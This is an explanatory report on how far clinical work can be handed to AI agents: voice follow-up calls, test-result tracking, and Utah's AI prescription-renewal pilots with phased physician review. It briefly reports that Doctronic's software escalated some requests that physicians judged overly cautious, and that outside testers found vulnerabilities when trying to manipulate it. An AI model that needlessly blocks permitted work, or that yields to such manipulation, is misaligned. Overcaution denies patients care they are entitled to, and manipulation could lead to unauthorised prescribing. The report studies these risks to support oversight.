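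This needn't make the advice worse. Raters found the drafted answers more accurate and more complete than those written from scratch, and judged seven of them potentially harmful, compared with 14 of the others. One surgeon pointed out that a hospital would want all its doctors to give the same answer about when to come back after surgery. But nobody at the hospital had chosen one week as the standard for washing hair. It came from the model, and would have become the hospital's advice because each surgeon thought it close enough. A hospital can avoid this by agreeing on its own answers to common questions and giving them to the model.

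Physicians sometimes correct a draft's advice. In an example from Groningen, the draft told a patient recovering from norovirus to wait three weeks before sending a stool sample, and the physician changed it to four. But in the Boston study, physicians who started from drafts wrote more similar replies. The Indian study was small, and its questions came without a patient's chart. When answering a real patient, the surgeon might have known that the patient's eye was healing slowly and cared more about the second week.

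### Calls that follow a script

In an automated call, the patient hears what the agent says before any clinician can approve it. The hospital can approve the questions beforehand and review the result afterwards, but during the call the agent's speech has the highest of the five grades of authority. Miura and colleagues would not allow any AI text to reach a patient without documented human review. Taken literally, their rule would forbid any call in which a language model generates the wording as the call proceeds.

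The best-studied product avoids this problem by following a script. Dora, made by Ufonia, phones patients three to four weeks after routine cataract surgery. *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* explains how it works in the English National Health Service. Fixed rules choose each line Dora says as it covers redness, pain, vision problems, flashing lights and floaters (specks that drift across the field of view). Other fixed rules turn the answers into a recommendation of "Pass" or "Fail", which goes to a clinician with a report of the call. The 2021 plan for the British study, *Safety and Acceptability of a Natural Language Artificial Intelligence Assistant*, adds that patients can ask when they may drive, swim or stop their eye drops.

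*Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care* gives the main British result. Meinert and colleagues tested Dora at several hospitals and found a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 86% for identifying patients who needed further management. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a problem whom the call flags, and specificity is the share of patients without one whom it passes. Suppose 1,000 patients get the call and 100 of them have a problem:

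| | Dora says Fail | Dora says Pass |
|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with a problem | 94 | 6 |
| 900 patients without a problem | 126 | 774 |

A clinician who follows up only the 220 patients marked "Fail" avoids 780 conversations but misses six people. To find one of those six, she would have to review about 130 "Pass" reports, and that patient's report might show nothing unusual. *Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care* concludes that the result justifies further trials but not replacing visits as a general practice.

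Follow-up calls can miss problems that cause no symptoms, even when a clinician reviews the calls. *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation*, a Dutch study with co-authors from Ufonia, compared the Dutch version of Dora with an ordinary telephone consultation one week after surgery and found 100% sensitivity. At four weeks the patients also had an in-person examination, which found problems in four people without symptoms. Dora had missed all four, and so had the clinician who reviewed the calls. The clinician had only the patients' answers to go on, so her approval could not make up for the missing eye examination.

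The Dutch version treats an incomplete answer as a possible problem. This causes more false alarms, but a patient who mumbles or hangs up halfway does not get a "Pass".

### Calls with a language model

A scripted call works well after a standard operation with a handful of known complications, but patients who have been in hospital for heart failure may bring up anything from swollen ankles to a lost prescription. In *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine*, Adams, Acosta and Rajpurkar (2025) argue that language models could handle such open conversations and extend the reach of care teams, though the authors acknowledge unsolved technical problems.

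The largest claims come from Hippocratic AI, an American company that sells voice agents. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin et al., 2026) reports more than 10 million patient calls and a clinical safety score of 99.9%. One model conducts the conversation, and more than 30 others supervise it. Some check for overdoses or unsuitable over-the-counter drugs, and others determine when a person should take over. The system can also pause to verify a sensitive step before taking it.

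In the company's own evaluation, its main model alone made errors in 7.4% of escalation decisions, while the full system, with the extra models, made errors in 0.07%. This supports the idea that a model should not be the only check on its own conversation. But no outside group appears to have confirmed the figures. The published escalation figures also do not separate missed emergencies from unnecessary transfers, which have very different consequences. If the safety score is a percentage of calls, the remaining 0.1% of 10 million would be 10,000 calls.

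Mukherjee and colleagues are more persuasive about the system's errors. Many apparent reasoning errors start as speech recognition errors, such as getting a drug's name wrong, swapping two digits in a blood pressure, or mistaking a voice on the television for the patient's. Their speech recognition still got 7.3% of medical terms wrong. A safe agent therefore has to read back important numbers and drug names, and ask again if the answer doesn't make sense.

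Ufonia's planned multilingual version of Dora combines the two approaches. A language model will conduct the conversation, and fixed rules will still determine whether the result is "Pass" or "Fail". The model therefore can't pass a patient on its own judgment, but the result still depends on what it records. If a patient says she sees "little flies" and the model doesn't record them as floaters, her result will be "Pass".

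There is much less independent evidence. Trivedi, Laranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI Phone Calls to Support Patients With Atrial Fibrillation*, ran a randomised trial in Sydney of AI calls to people with an irregular heartbeat after they left hospital. The trial was designed to test whether such calls are feasible, not whether they catch emergencies. In *Evaluation of an AI-assisted digital health follow-up system integrating humanistic care*, software followed 96 chemotherapy patients for three months and raised 214 alerts. Nurses judged that 187 of them (87%) needed further assessment or follow-up. So few false alarms would make the alerts worth reading, but the figure doesn't include sick patients who never triggered one.

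Hospitals should also compare voice agents with calls from people, not just with no call. *Effectiveness of Postdischarge Telephone Calls in Reducing Hospital Utilization* reports strong evidence for follow-up calls made by staff. It suggests using AI to choose which patients to call and to prompt the nurse during the conversation. The nurse can then hear the patient's breathing and react to it, but the hospital still has to pay for the nurse's time. HonorHealth told Becker's Hospital Review that its agents had let staff care for more patients with the same resources and that patients had accepted them surprisingly well, but these are an executive's impressions.

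### Results and appointments that nobody follows up

Some of the most serious failures after a visit happen because nobody acts. In *Variation in the Management of Test Results after Hospital Discharge*, 11 of 25 paediatric hospital doctors said they had missed a result in the past year, 11 weren't sure, and three said they had not.

Follow-up is even easier to miss when it is due months later. *Delivering Guideline-Concordant Care for Patients With High-Risk HPV and Normal Cytologic Findings* followed 13,158 American patients who had tested positive for a virus that can cause cervical cancer. Only 43.7% had the next test on time. Of those who did, 58.3% still had the infection or had got worse, and the same was probably true of many who dropped out of follow-up. Younger patients, Black patients and those on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, were less likely to have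 the test on time.

One cause is that each person thinks someone else is responsible. *Assessing Quality Gaps and Clinician Perspectives on AI Integration in Colorectal Cancer* found that it was often unclear who was responsible for genetic tests on tumours. Clinicians tracked the tests with personal lists, piles of pending cases and repeated emails, which worked until the clinicians got busy. In *Untimely follow-up after cervical cancer screening*, Belgian clinicians asked for automatic reminders and a single overview of what was outstanding.

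An agent could do much of the work of following up test results. When a radiologist recommends another scan in six months, the agent records the patient, the due date and the physician responsible. It then checks whether the scan has taken place. If it hasn't, the agent contacts the patient, offers an appointment and, after a set number of failed attempts, alerts the physician. It could follow up missed appointments the same way. *An AI-Powered Precision Patient Tracking System for Interdepartmental Patient Identification and Recall* describes a system for patients who have an abnormal result in one department but need treatment in another.

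Ordinary tracking software already seems to help. *Interventions to Improve Adherence to Clinical Guidelines for the Management and Follow-Up* reviewed ways to improve the follow-up of small lung growths, including electronic tracking, and every study favoured the new method. This agreement is a little suspicious, because hospitals where tracking failed may never have published their results.

A clinician should approve the rules for which results need follow-up and how soon, as well as any decision to close a case without that follow-up. The reminders in between can go out automatically if the hospital has approved their wording.

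The agent should also keep a case open until the record contains the scan or the visit. The patient might not read a reminder or come to an appointment, and the appointment might not even have been booked. Mukherjee and colleagues report that their main model alone got 13.7% of bookings wrong, while the full system, which checks the scheduling software during the call, got 0.1% wrong.

### Why an agent's silence is hard to review

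If the agent reports nothing about a patient, the physician can't tell why. The patient may have had the recommended scan, or the agent may have missed the recommendation in the radiologist's report, lost its connection to the laboratory, or left the patient off its list after she changed insurer. In the cervical screening study, one of the three health systems could not follow a quarter of its patients because they had left its insurance plan.

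Detection rates for drafts don't apply here, because the physician never receives anything to read. Sampling helps only a little. Suppose a hospital checks 300 patients about whom the agent reported nothing and finds no missed cases. By the rule of thumb used earlier for rare events, up to 1% of such patients could still be missed cases, or up to 200 people among 20,000 patients a year.

A hospital can check whether the agent has lost track of any patients by accounting for every scan that was due. Each scan due in March should be done, cancelled for a stated reason, or still open. If 500 were due, 430 took place and a physician cancelled 20, the agent's list should contain 50 open cases. If it contains only 35, then 15 patients are missing from the list, and someone can look for them by name. The hospital has to take the figure of 500 from the orders in the record and not from the agent,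 because otherwise the same fault could remove a patient from both the total and the list of open cases.

This still misses recommendations that appear only in the text of a report and never became orders. For those, the hospital could require radiologists to enter the follow-up date in a separate field, or have staff read a sample of reports. The agent should also send a daily message stating how many cases it checked and when, even if it found nothing. A message that it checked none of 1,200 cases would alert staff to a broken connection, which they might otherwise not notice for weeks.

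### A heart-failure patient reports weight gain

Suppose an agent phones the heart-failure patient from the earlier sections four days after he returns home. His cardiology team set the rules for the call before he left hospital. Because rapid weight gain can mean that fluid is building up again, the team included a rule that a nurse must speak to him the same day if he gains 2 kg or more. This figure is illustrative, and a real team would choose a limit for each patient.

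The agent confirms the patient's name and date of birth, then asks for this morning's weight. He says 84.5 kg, and the agent reads the number back because a swapped digit could hide weight gain. He weighed 82 kg at discharge, so he has gained 2.5 kg. The agent may ask whether he is more breathless, can lie flat, has swollen legs, has taken his diuretic every day, and used the same scales. It should ask about breathing before the scales, since it may need to stop the questions because of his answer.

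| What the patient reports | What the agent may say | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| Severe breathlessness, chest pain, fainting or new confusion | He needs emergency help now | Stop asking questions, connect him to the emergency service and alert the team |
| A gain of 2 kg or more, without those symptoms | His care plan requires a nurse to speak to him today | Transfer the call to a nurse |
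| A smaller gain, no new symptoms, all tablets taken | The team will see his weight, and these are the signs that mean he should call | Record the answers for review that day and phone again tomorrow |
| Missed tablets, an unclear answer, or a question about his dose | A nurse will help him with this | Transfer the call to a nurse |

The agent may repeat the dose on the patient's signed prescription. It must not tell him to take an extra tablet, even if most nurses would give that advice, because his kidneys might not tolerate it and the agent has no recent blood test. It also must not tell him that the weight gain is probably nothing. That is a medical judgement, and a patient who believes it might not call back if he gets worse.

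Some situations need a nurse whatever the patient's weight. Miura and colleagues would escalate cases that fall outside the protocol, patients in vulnerable circumstances and patients who keep making contact. The agent should also transfer anyone who asks for a person. A patient who says "I just don't feel right" needs a nurse too, because weight rules don't cover that complaint, and the agent should not press him for a more specific answer.

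The handover can fail too. The nurse needs the two weights, the symptoms, the tablets the patient has taken and what the agent has already told him, so that he doesn't have to repeat it all while short of breath. The agent should stay on the line until she confirms that she has the case. If nobody answers within two minutes, the call goes to the doctor on duty. If the line drops, the agent phones the patient back once and alerts the nurse at the same time. A note in her inbox would not be enough, because she might not open it until the next morning.

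## Orders and prescription renewals

When the nurse takes over the heart-failure patient's call, his cardiologist may decide to double his diuretic dose and check his kidney function a week later. An agent could prepare both orders for the cardiologist to sign, or send them directly to the pharmacy and laboratory. Utah is testing how much of this authority software can have, starting with prescription renewals.

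### Pending an order and placing it

A pended order waits in the record for a signature, while a placed order goes to the pharmacy or laboratory. In the FHIR data standard, the only difference between the two can be whether a prescription's status field is set to "draft" or "active". A hospital that wants its agents only to pend orders therefore has to block their accounts from setting the status to "active".

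A pended order can be correct in itself and still cause harm. Suppose the patient takes 40 mg a day of furosemide, a common diuretic, and the agent pends a prescription for 80 mg without cancelling the old one. If the cardiologist signs and both prescriptions stay active, the patient may take 120 mg. The higher dose also calls for a blood test, since furosemide can lower his potassium and strain his kidneys, but the cardiologist may sign the prescription and overlook the test further down the list. The agent should present the new prescription, the cancellation and the test as one set.

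Many renewals already reach clinicians in a queue. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes covering clinicians approving refill requests with limited review of each patient's recent tests and blood pressure, though it notes that precise national data are scarce. If an agent prepares the requests for such a queue, the clinician's signature may add little protection.

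### Renewing a drug and starting one

| | Renewing a stable drug | Starting a new drug |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | A clinician has already made it | The prescriber has to make or confirm it |
| Drug and dose | A clinician has already chosen them | The prescriber has to compare the alternatives |
| Side effects | The patient has already taken the drug | Nobody knows how this patient will react |
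| Typical error | Missing a change since the last prescription | Choosing the wrong drug or dose from the outset |
| If nothing happens | The patient may run out | The illness remains untreated |

Renewing a prescription is usually safer to delegate than changing its dose, because a clinician has already made the hardest part of the decision. Changing the dose is more like writing a new prescription, since the prescriber has to judge how the patient will respond.

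A patient's condition may change between renewals of the same drug. Kidney function may have worsened, the patient may have become pregnant, or another doctor may have added a drug that interacts with the first. The American College of Physicians points out that a refill request may be a chance to spot a worsening condition or a complication of the drug. For example, a heart-failure patient who asks for more diuretic two weeks early may be taking extra tablets because he is short of breath. Software that treats the request as purely administrative would miss this.

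### How the Utah pilot works

Doctronic, a company that runs a medical chatbot and sells video visits with physicians, is testing software that decides whether to renew a prescription. State and federal laws do not technically allow AI to do this. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

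The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's software to renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. The software may not start a drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance, such as an opioid. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title. It runs for 12 months and can be extended once, for up to 12 more.

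The state says about 190 drugs are eligible. LaRocco and colleagues give 192, citing Michelle Mello's 2026 *JAMA Health Forum* article on the pilot. The list includes common drugs for blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and depression, as well as contraceptives, blood thinners and furosemide.

A request goes through five steps:

1. An outside service verifies the patient's identity.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name and reads the drug and dose.
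3. The software checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription and dispensing records. If it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule, a physician takes over.
4. The software asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and any blood tests the drug requires.
5. It applies clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or escalates the case to a physician.

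The software must also escalate when it finds conflicting information or signs of a complication. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI and can send it to a Doctronic physician if they have concerns.

Physician review decreases over three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
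| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, after the software has acted |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The state also requires each phase to be consistently safe before the next can begin, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a weaker phase 2, in which the company samples 10% of cases. The plan may have changed since the signing, because the state can amend it in writing.

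In phase 1 the software only prepares an action, the third of the five grades of authority, although news reports often called it autonomous from the start. From phase 2 the prescription goes out before any physician review, and the pharmacist may be the only professional who can stop it before the patient takes the drug. A physician can still be named as the prescriber, and Utah agreed not to discipline Doctronic's clinicians merely for being named on a renewal that the software authorised. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) draws on articles by Mello and by Sara Gerke and colleagues to warn that human review in such pilots becomes episodic instead of continuous.

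### What 250 reviewed patients can show

The signed agreement requires physician review only for the first 250 patients overall, but *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review, citing Politico, stated that physicians were reviewing the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class.

Even a perfect result in 250 cases would leave some doubt. The 3/n rule of thumb used earlier for rare events comes from the chance of finding no errors in n renewals, which is (1 − p)^n if the true error rate is p and errors occur independently. Setting this chance to 5% gives the limit at 95% confidence:

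(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If physicians found no errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be about 3/250, or 1.2%. At that rate, 1,200 of every 100,000 renewals would be wrong.

This limit would apply to blood thinners, antidepressants and every other class separately if each class had 250 renewals. But there are only 250 patients in total, little more than one for each drug on the list, so a low overall error rate could hide a high one in the most dangerous class. If 20 of the patients took a blood thinner and physicians found all 20 renewals correct, the error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as about 15%.

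The calculation also assumes that the reviewing physicians notice every error. If their detection rate is d, the limit rises to 3/(n × d). If they detect one third of errors, about what physicians achieved in the simulated inbox, the true error rate could be as high as 3.6% even when they find no errors in 250 renewals. Reviewing another 1,000 patients with no errors found would lower the limit to about 0.7% at the same detection rate, which would be reassuring for a moisturiser but less so for a drug that can cause a fatal bleed.

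### Results so far

This calculation assumes a perfect record, which the pilot has not produced. In the first five months, Doctronic's software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, according to results the state published in May 2026 and Fierce Healthcare reported. The table shows the published percentages as numbers per 1,000 requests.

| Software's decision | Physicians' judgment | Requests per 1,000 |
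|---|---|---|
| Renew | The first physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | The first wanted more information, but the second agreed | 43 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Escalate | Escalation was appropriate | 193 |
| Escalate | Escalation was overly cautious | 87 |

At least one physician therefore supported 97% of the recommended renewals. The review method favors the software, because a second physician looked only at cases where the first had not agreed. A second physician might also have rejected some of the 655 cases that the first approved. However, the 22 cases that neither physician approved were not necessarily dangerous, since the first physician's objection was a lack of information.

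The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. More importantly, they judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If the software failed to ask about a new drug, the physician could agree with it and both could be wrong. Similarly, in the cataract follow-up calls, the clinician missed the same symptomless problems as the AI. The American College of Physicians argues that agreement rates alone don't establish that the software is safe to use independently. The state's AI office has started an independent review.

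Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests after these results. That would reduce the 87 unnecessary escalations, but the system would also approve some requests that a physician should see, unless it can distinguish the unnecessary escalations from the 193 appropriate ones.

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as ranging from none to minor-to-moderate. Outside testers who tried to manipulate the software found potential vulnerabilities, but the state considered harm to ordinary users unlikely and said hard stops prevent unauthorised dispensing of controlled drugs. The state didn't yet have robust evidence of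 benefits. The pilot was still in phase 1 seven months after launch, so these results come from a period when a physician had to approve every renewal.

### Missing records and riskier drugs

Doctronic's software can recommend a renewal without seeing the patient's medical record. Dispensing data show what the pharmacy supplied, but not the latest kidney result or a new diagnosis. If the cardiologist told the heart-failure patient at his last visit to stop a drug, the old prescription may still look active. The software also can't examine patients. Drug Topics (2026) gives the example of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, where a pharmacist can measure the patient's blood pressure before a renewal.

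In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered three responses: requiring either access to the patient's record or a free telehealth visit, requiring Doctronic to recommend them and record why patients declined, or leaving the pilot unchanged. It recommended the second. A strict requirement could exclude people without a regular doctor, an estimated 22.1% of adults in Utah, who might benefit most from the service.

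The Office also argued that ordinary care often goes ahead with incomplete records. Utah pharmacists, for example, may already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation. But the Office acknowledged that a pharmacist can talk to the patient in person and may know their history, and that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

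The Office also gave two weaker reasons for considering mandatory records less necessary. The first was that physicians review every renewal in phase 1, but that protection ends with phase 1, and the software would then depend more heavily on the record. The second was that drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring are excluded. Yet the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose depends on blood tests, and the same memorandum proposes laboratory checks for several other drugs on the list.

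The Office proposed tighter rules for the drugs that worried members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards:

| Drug | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeat | Remove it from the list, along with similar drugs |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Ask about bleeding, interacting drugs and planned procedures before each refill, and escalate if any answer is yes; require current blood tests and regular physician visits |
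| Prednisone and similar steroids | Never renew a short course automatically; for long-term prednisone, require a physician visit by day 60 and then every quarter |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90 |

These rules are a practical way to separate tasks by risk. The software can still handle the request, but for some drugs it can't approve a renewal until a physician has seen the patient. The rules also show that "prescription renewal" is too broad a category for a single level of approval.

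The state developed these proposals after a dispute with its own medical board. In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, which called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI office and the board have since set up a joint working group.

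### From renewals to new prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah announced three more health pilots. One, with August AI, covers renewals for stable adults. At first, physicians again review renewals before release. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that the software also screens for drug interactions, gaps in treatment and suicidality. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* puts the pilot's initial list at about 148 drugs and describes changes from the Doctronic pilot, including outside evaluators, a drug list sorted by risk and better links to medical records.

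Another pilot goes beyond renewals to new prescriptions. Nolla Health's software will prescribe certain drugs for mild to moderate acne under phased oversight by clinicians. In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, calls acne common and comparatively low risk. The condition is, but the risk also depends on the drug, and some acne treatments can harm an unborn child. The software will need to ask about pregnancy and act on the answer, even though a patient may not know she is pregnant.

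An algorithm has already written new prescriptions for hospital patients. LaRocco and colleagues know of only one published prospective trial of autonomous AI prescribing, which Chen and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* in 2025. The trial's algorithm, daGOAT, analysed laboratory data from patients who had received a transplant from a half-matched donor. It then prescribed an immunosuppressant to prevent severe graft-versus-host disease, in which the donor's immune cells attack the patient's body. Physicians could veto the prescription, so daGOAT had the fourth grade of authority.

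Although daGOAT started a drug instead of renewing one, its task was much narrower than Doctronic's. It covered one preventive treatment for one complication in transplant patients. Hospitals test these patients' blood often after the transplant, so a mistake is more likely to be noticed than in someone who requests a prescription from home. The trial therefore supports testing automated prescribing one decision at a time, but it is weak evidence for giving software general authority to prescribe.

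### H.R. 238 and the case on access and cost

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would open the way to that general authority by allowing AI to qualify as a practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs. The states and the FDA would have a role in authorising the AI. Unlike the Doctronic agreement, the bill isn't limited to renewals.

The main arguments for automated prescribing are better access and lower cost, and Utah officials and Doctronic have made both for renewals. All but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least part of the county, according to Doctronic's proposal. A new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment. The company charges $4 for a renewal, Becker's Hospital Review reports, compared with $39 for one of its video visits. The state also cites estimates linking failure to take medicines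 as prescribed to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100–300 billion in avoidable spending.

Automated renewals could prevent only part of that harm. Doctronic's Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription, a figure that includes people who cannot afford the drug. Faster renewals don't help those people, or patients who stopped taking a drug because of side effects such as dizziness.

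Patients could also get some of the benefit while keeping the physician's approval. If the software gathers the history at midnight and a physician signs in the morning, the patient avoids the appointment and the journey. That works for a patient who asks a few days before running out. But even the $5 of physician time assumed in the earlier example would exceed the $4 fee, so a company that wants to keep the price this low has a strong reason to move beyond phase 1.

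New prescriptions have greater potential benefit than renewals, but also greater risk. Someone with untreated high blood pressure and no doctor has no prescription to renew, so software limited to renewals can't help her. But software that starts her treatment also has to check the diagnosis and choose a suitable drug, and the Utah results don't cover either task.

Some physicians want laws against using AI as a substitute for a physician in prescribing, and Tyroch (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, proposed that the AMA draft model legislation to that effect. The AMA's existing policy is less absolute. It calls for a qualified human in the loop for medical decisions "with few exceptions", and for a physician to be involved earlier where the potential harm is greater.

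### What 136 prescribers would permit

LaRocco and colleagues asked 136 US clinicians with prescribing authority whether they supported AI prescribing without a clinician's sign-off. Three quarters were physicians, and most of the rest were nurse practitioners. Of the 136, 86% used AI at work.

Support was highest, at 23.5%, for refills of low-risk drugs in patients without complex conditions. It fell to 14% for the same refills in patients with complex conditions. For high-risk refills and all new prescriptions, support was about 5% or less, whether or not the patient was complex. These prescribers were therefore more open to refills than to new prescriptions mainly when the drug was low-risk.

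Of the respondents, 67.4% would not permit AI prescribing without a mechanism that stops the agent and brings in a clinician when its calibrated confidence is too low. Respondents also rated the safety of two agents relative to one that never escalates, on a five-point scale with a midpoint of 3. The agent with calibrated escalation averaged 3.71 and the one with uncalibrated escalation averaged 2.06, so they considered unreliable escalation less safe than none. A plausible reason is that clinicians relax when they expect the agent to escalate. Only 5.3% wanted AI companies to set the confidence threshold, while 59.5% chose a regulator or another independent or shared body.

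What respondents wanted the agent to display depended on why it was unsure. When several treatments were reasonable, 71.0% wanted to see the competing options and 15.3% wanted no recommendation. When the agent had seen too few similar cases, a plurality of 46.9% wanted no recommendation, while 36.9% wanted to see the options.

The researchers also described four cases in which an AI prescription caused a serious reaction, and asked respondents how much responsibility each party should bear. In every case, respondents assigned more to the organisations (the developer, the regulator and the health system) than to the clinician and the patient. The gap was smallest when the agent had reported low confidence and escalated, and the clinician had agreed with its choice. Respondents assigned the clinician slightly less responsibility if the agent was highly confident. They assigned patients the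 least responsibility in all four cases, even though the patients had consented to the use of AI.

In written comments, some clinicians feared being blamed for the software's mistakes. One pointed out that refill requests help clinicians track how often they see a patient and when follow-up is due. An agent that handles renewals on its own would need to give clinicians that information, or the practice could lose contact with patients whose prescriptions keep being renewed.

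Most respondents came from one university-associated hospital system, and clinicians with strong views may have been more likely to answer. The 23.5% represents about 32 people. Even if the respondents had been a random sample, the true figure could be between about 16% and 31%. Clinicians also have an interest in assigning responsibility to someone else. Respondents were asked only about hypothetical agents. The survey did not test whether they would accept the same responsibility with only a minute to review an unfamiliar patient's case, as many would have when a prescription is escalated to them.

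## Tasks clinicians want to keep

In the survey by LaRocco and colleagues, prescribers were more willing to let software renew a low-risk drug than start a new one. Clinicians in other studies also distinguish routine work from work that requires judgement. But researchers have asked clinicians different questions, and a physician who thinks an agent could do a task may still not want it to.

### What clinicians say about each task

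Aránguiz Dias and colleagues' American interviewees said agents work today in documentation, billing, scheduling and prior authorisation, and in decision support that a clinician approves. They considered three things out of reach: diagnosis without a physician, complex clinical reasoning over many steps, and real-time intervention in acute care. One of them, a doctoral student in biomedical data science, did not think "we're ever going to want to automate diagnosis". Few of the 20 were practising clinicians, so the interviews mainly show what people who build and study these systems expect hospitals to allow.

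For *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026. These clinicians were more comfortable handing over scheduling, documentation and coordination than work that involves uncertainty, risk or professional judgement. The researchers call the arrangement "delegated agency", which varies by how much work the software takes over and how closely people stay involved. An agent might run a whole discharge under close supervision, or send a single reminder with none. The interviewees had volunteered, and they mostly described their expectations of agents rather than their experience with them.

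Two surveys of mental health care give figures by task. In *Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Care*, Alsalman (2026) asked 34 psychiatrists and 66 family physicians in Saudi Arabia how likely they thought it was that future AI could fully replace clinicians in each of ten tasks. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Use in Routine Mental Health Practice Among Australian Clinicians* reports how clinicians who had used AI for a task compared it with a human. A dash means no comparable figure is available.

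| Task | Saudi physicians who thought full replacement likely | Australian users who rated AI better than a human |
|---|---|---|
| Records or administrative documents | 79% | 72% |
| Diagnosis | 58% | 45% |
| Interviewing or chatting with the patient | 53% | 43% |
| Treatment planning | 48% | 39% |
| Detecting homicidal thoughts | 30% | – |
| Empathetic care | 24% | – |
| Detecting suicidal thoughts | 8% | – |

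The four tasks that appear in both surveys come in the same order. The Saudi question was about ability, so the 58% for diagnosis doesn't mean most physicians would permit it. The question was also about replacing the clinician entirely, so the 8% for suicidal thoughts doesn't mean 92% would reject a screening tool. The gap between suicidal and homicidal thoughts is smaller than it looks. Their average scores on the six-point scale were 2.73 and 2.82, so many physicians probably chose "somewhat unlikely" for suicidal thoughts. Alsalman aimed for at least 384 respondents and got 100.

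Outside mental health, *Determinants of AI Adoption in Healthcare* reports survey answers from 116 doctors at one hospital in North India. About 60% thought it likely that AI could be used to identify drug interactions, 44% to diagnose, and only 26% to triage (decide who gets care first). Some hospitals already let software sort patient messages by urgency, so clinicians may be wary of delegating a task that vendors treat as routine.

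### The AMA survey and its two usage figures

The largest recent survey is the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, which 1,692 US physicians answered in January and February. It is also the source of two conflicting figures for how many physicians use AI.

Of the 1,342 physicians who answered the usage question, 72% selected at least one of 17 uses, 9% were unsure which tools their practice offered, and 19% reported no use. The AMA combines the first two groups into an 81% figure for "awareness or use", but its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, presents that figure as use and compares it with 38% in 2023. The 38% includes only physicians who named a use, so the comparable figure for 2026 is 72%, which TechTarget reports. Use has therefore nearly doubled since 2023, and the 81% that Garewal cites is too high.

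The published results include no direct question about which tasks physicians want to keep, but they show that 39% used AI to summarise research and 17% to assist with diagnosis. Physicians aren't opposed to giving up clinical work as such, since 70% thought AI could improve their wellbeing by taking over some of it.

The survey's closest question on this topic was about patients' own use of AI. Sixty-eight percent of the physicians were happy for patients to ask AI about medicines and side effects at least sometimes, but 49% would never or rarely want patients to use it to interpret pathology results. According to the survey's summary, nearly half would "never" want this for pathology or radiology results, but only 26% chose "never" for pathology.

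### The tasks they hold back

Interviewees mention diagnosis under uncertainty more than any other task. If the heart-failure patient becomes breathless again, he may have excess fluid, pneumonia or a clot in the lung, and the treatments differ. An agent can list the possibilities and suggest tests. Clinicians want to decide which explanation to act on, and whether to change treatment before the test results arrive.

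Developers and researchers are cautious about suicide and violence too. Alan switched its chatbot off in psychological emergencies, and the Boston study of AMIE excluded mental health complaints. But an agent could do some steps of a risk assessment, such as asking every patient about suicidal thoughts and alerting a clinician to any worrying answer. In the Australian survey, 49% of users rated AI better than a human at screening or triage questionnaires. Deciding that a patient is safe to go home is riskier, because a patient wrongly sent home may be left without help.

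The evidence is less direct for breaking bad news, obtaining consent, and setting goals of care (deciding whether treatment should aim mainly at a longer life, comfort or time at home). The closest item in the Saudi survey is empathetic care. An agent could prepare the scan images for a conversation about cancer, or explain an operation to the patient the evening before. Breaking bad news also requires someone who can see how the patient reacts and stop talking when the patient has heard enough.

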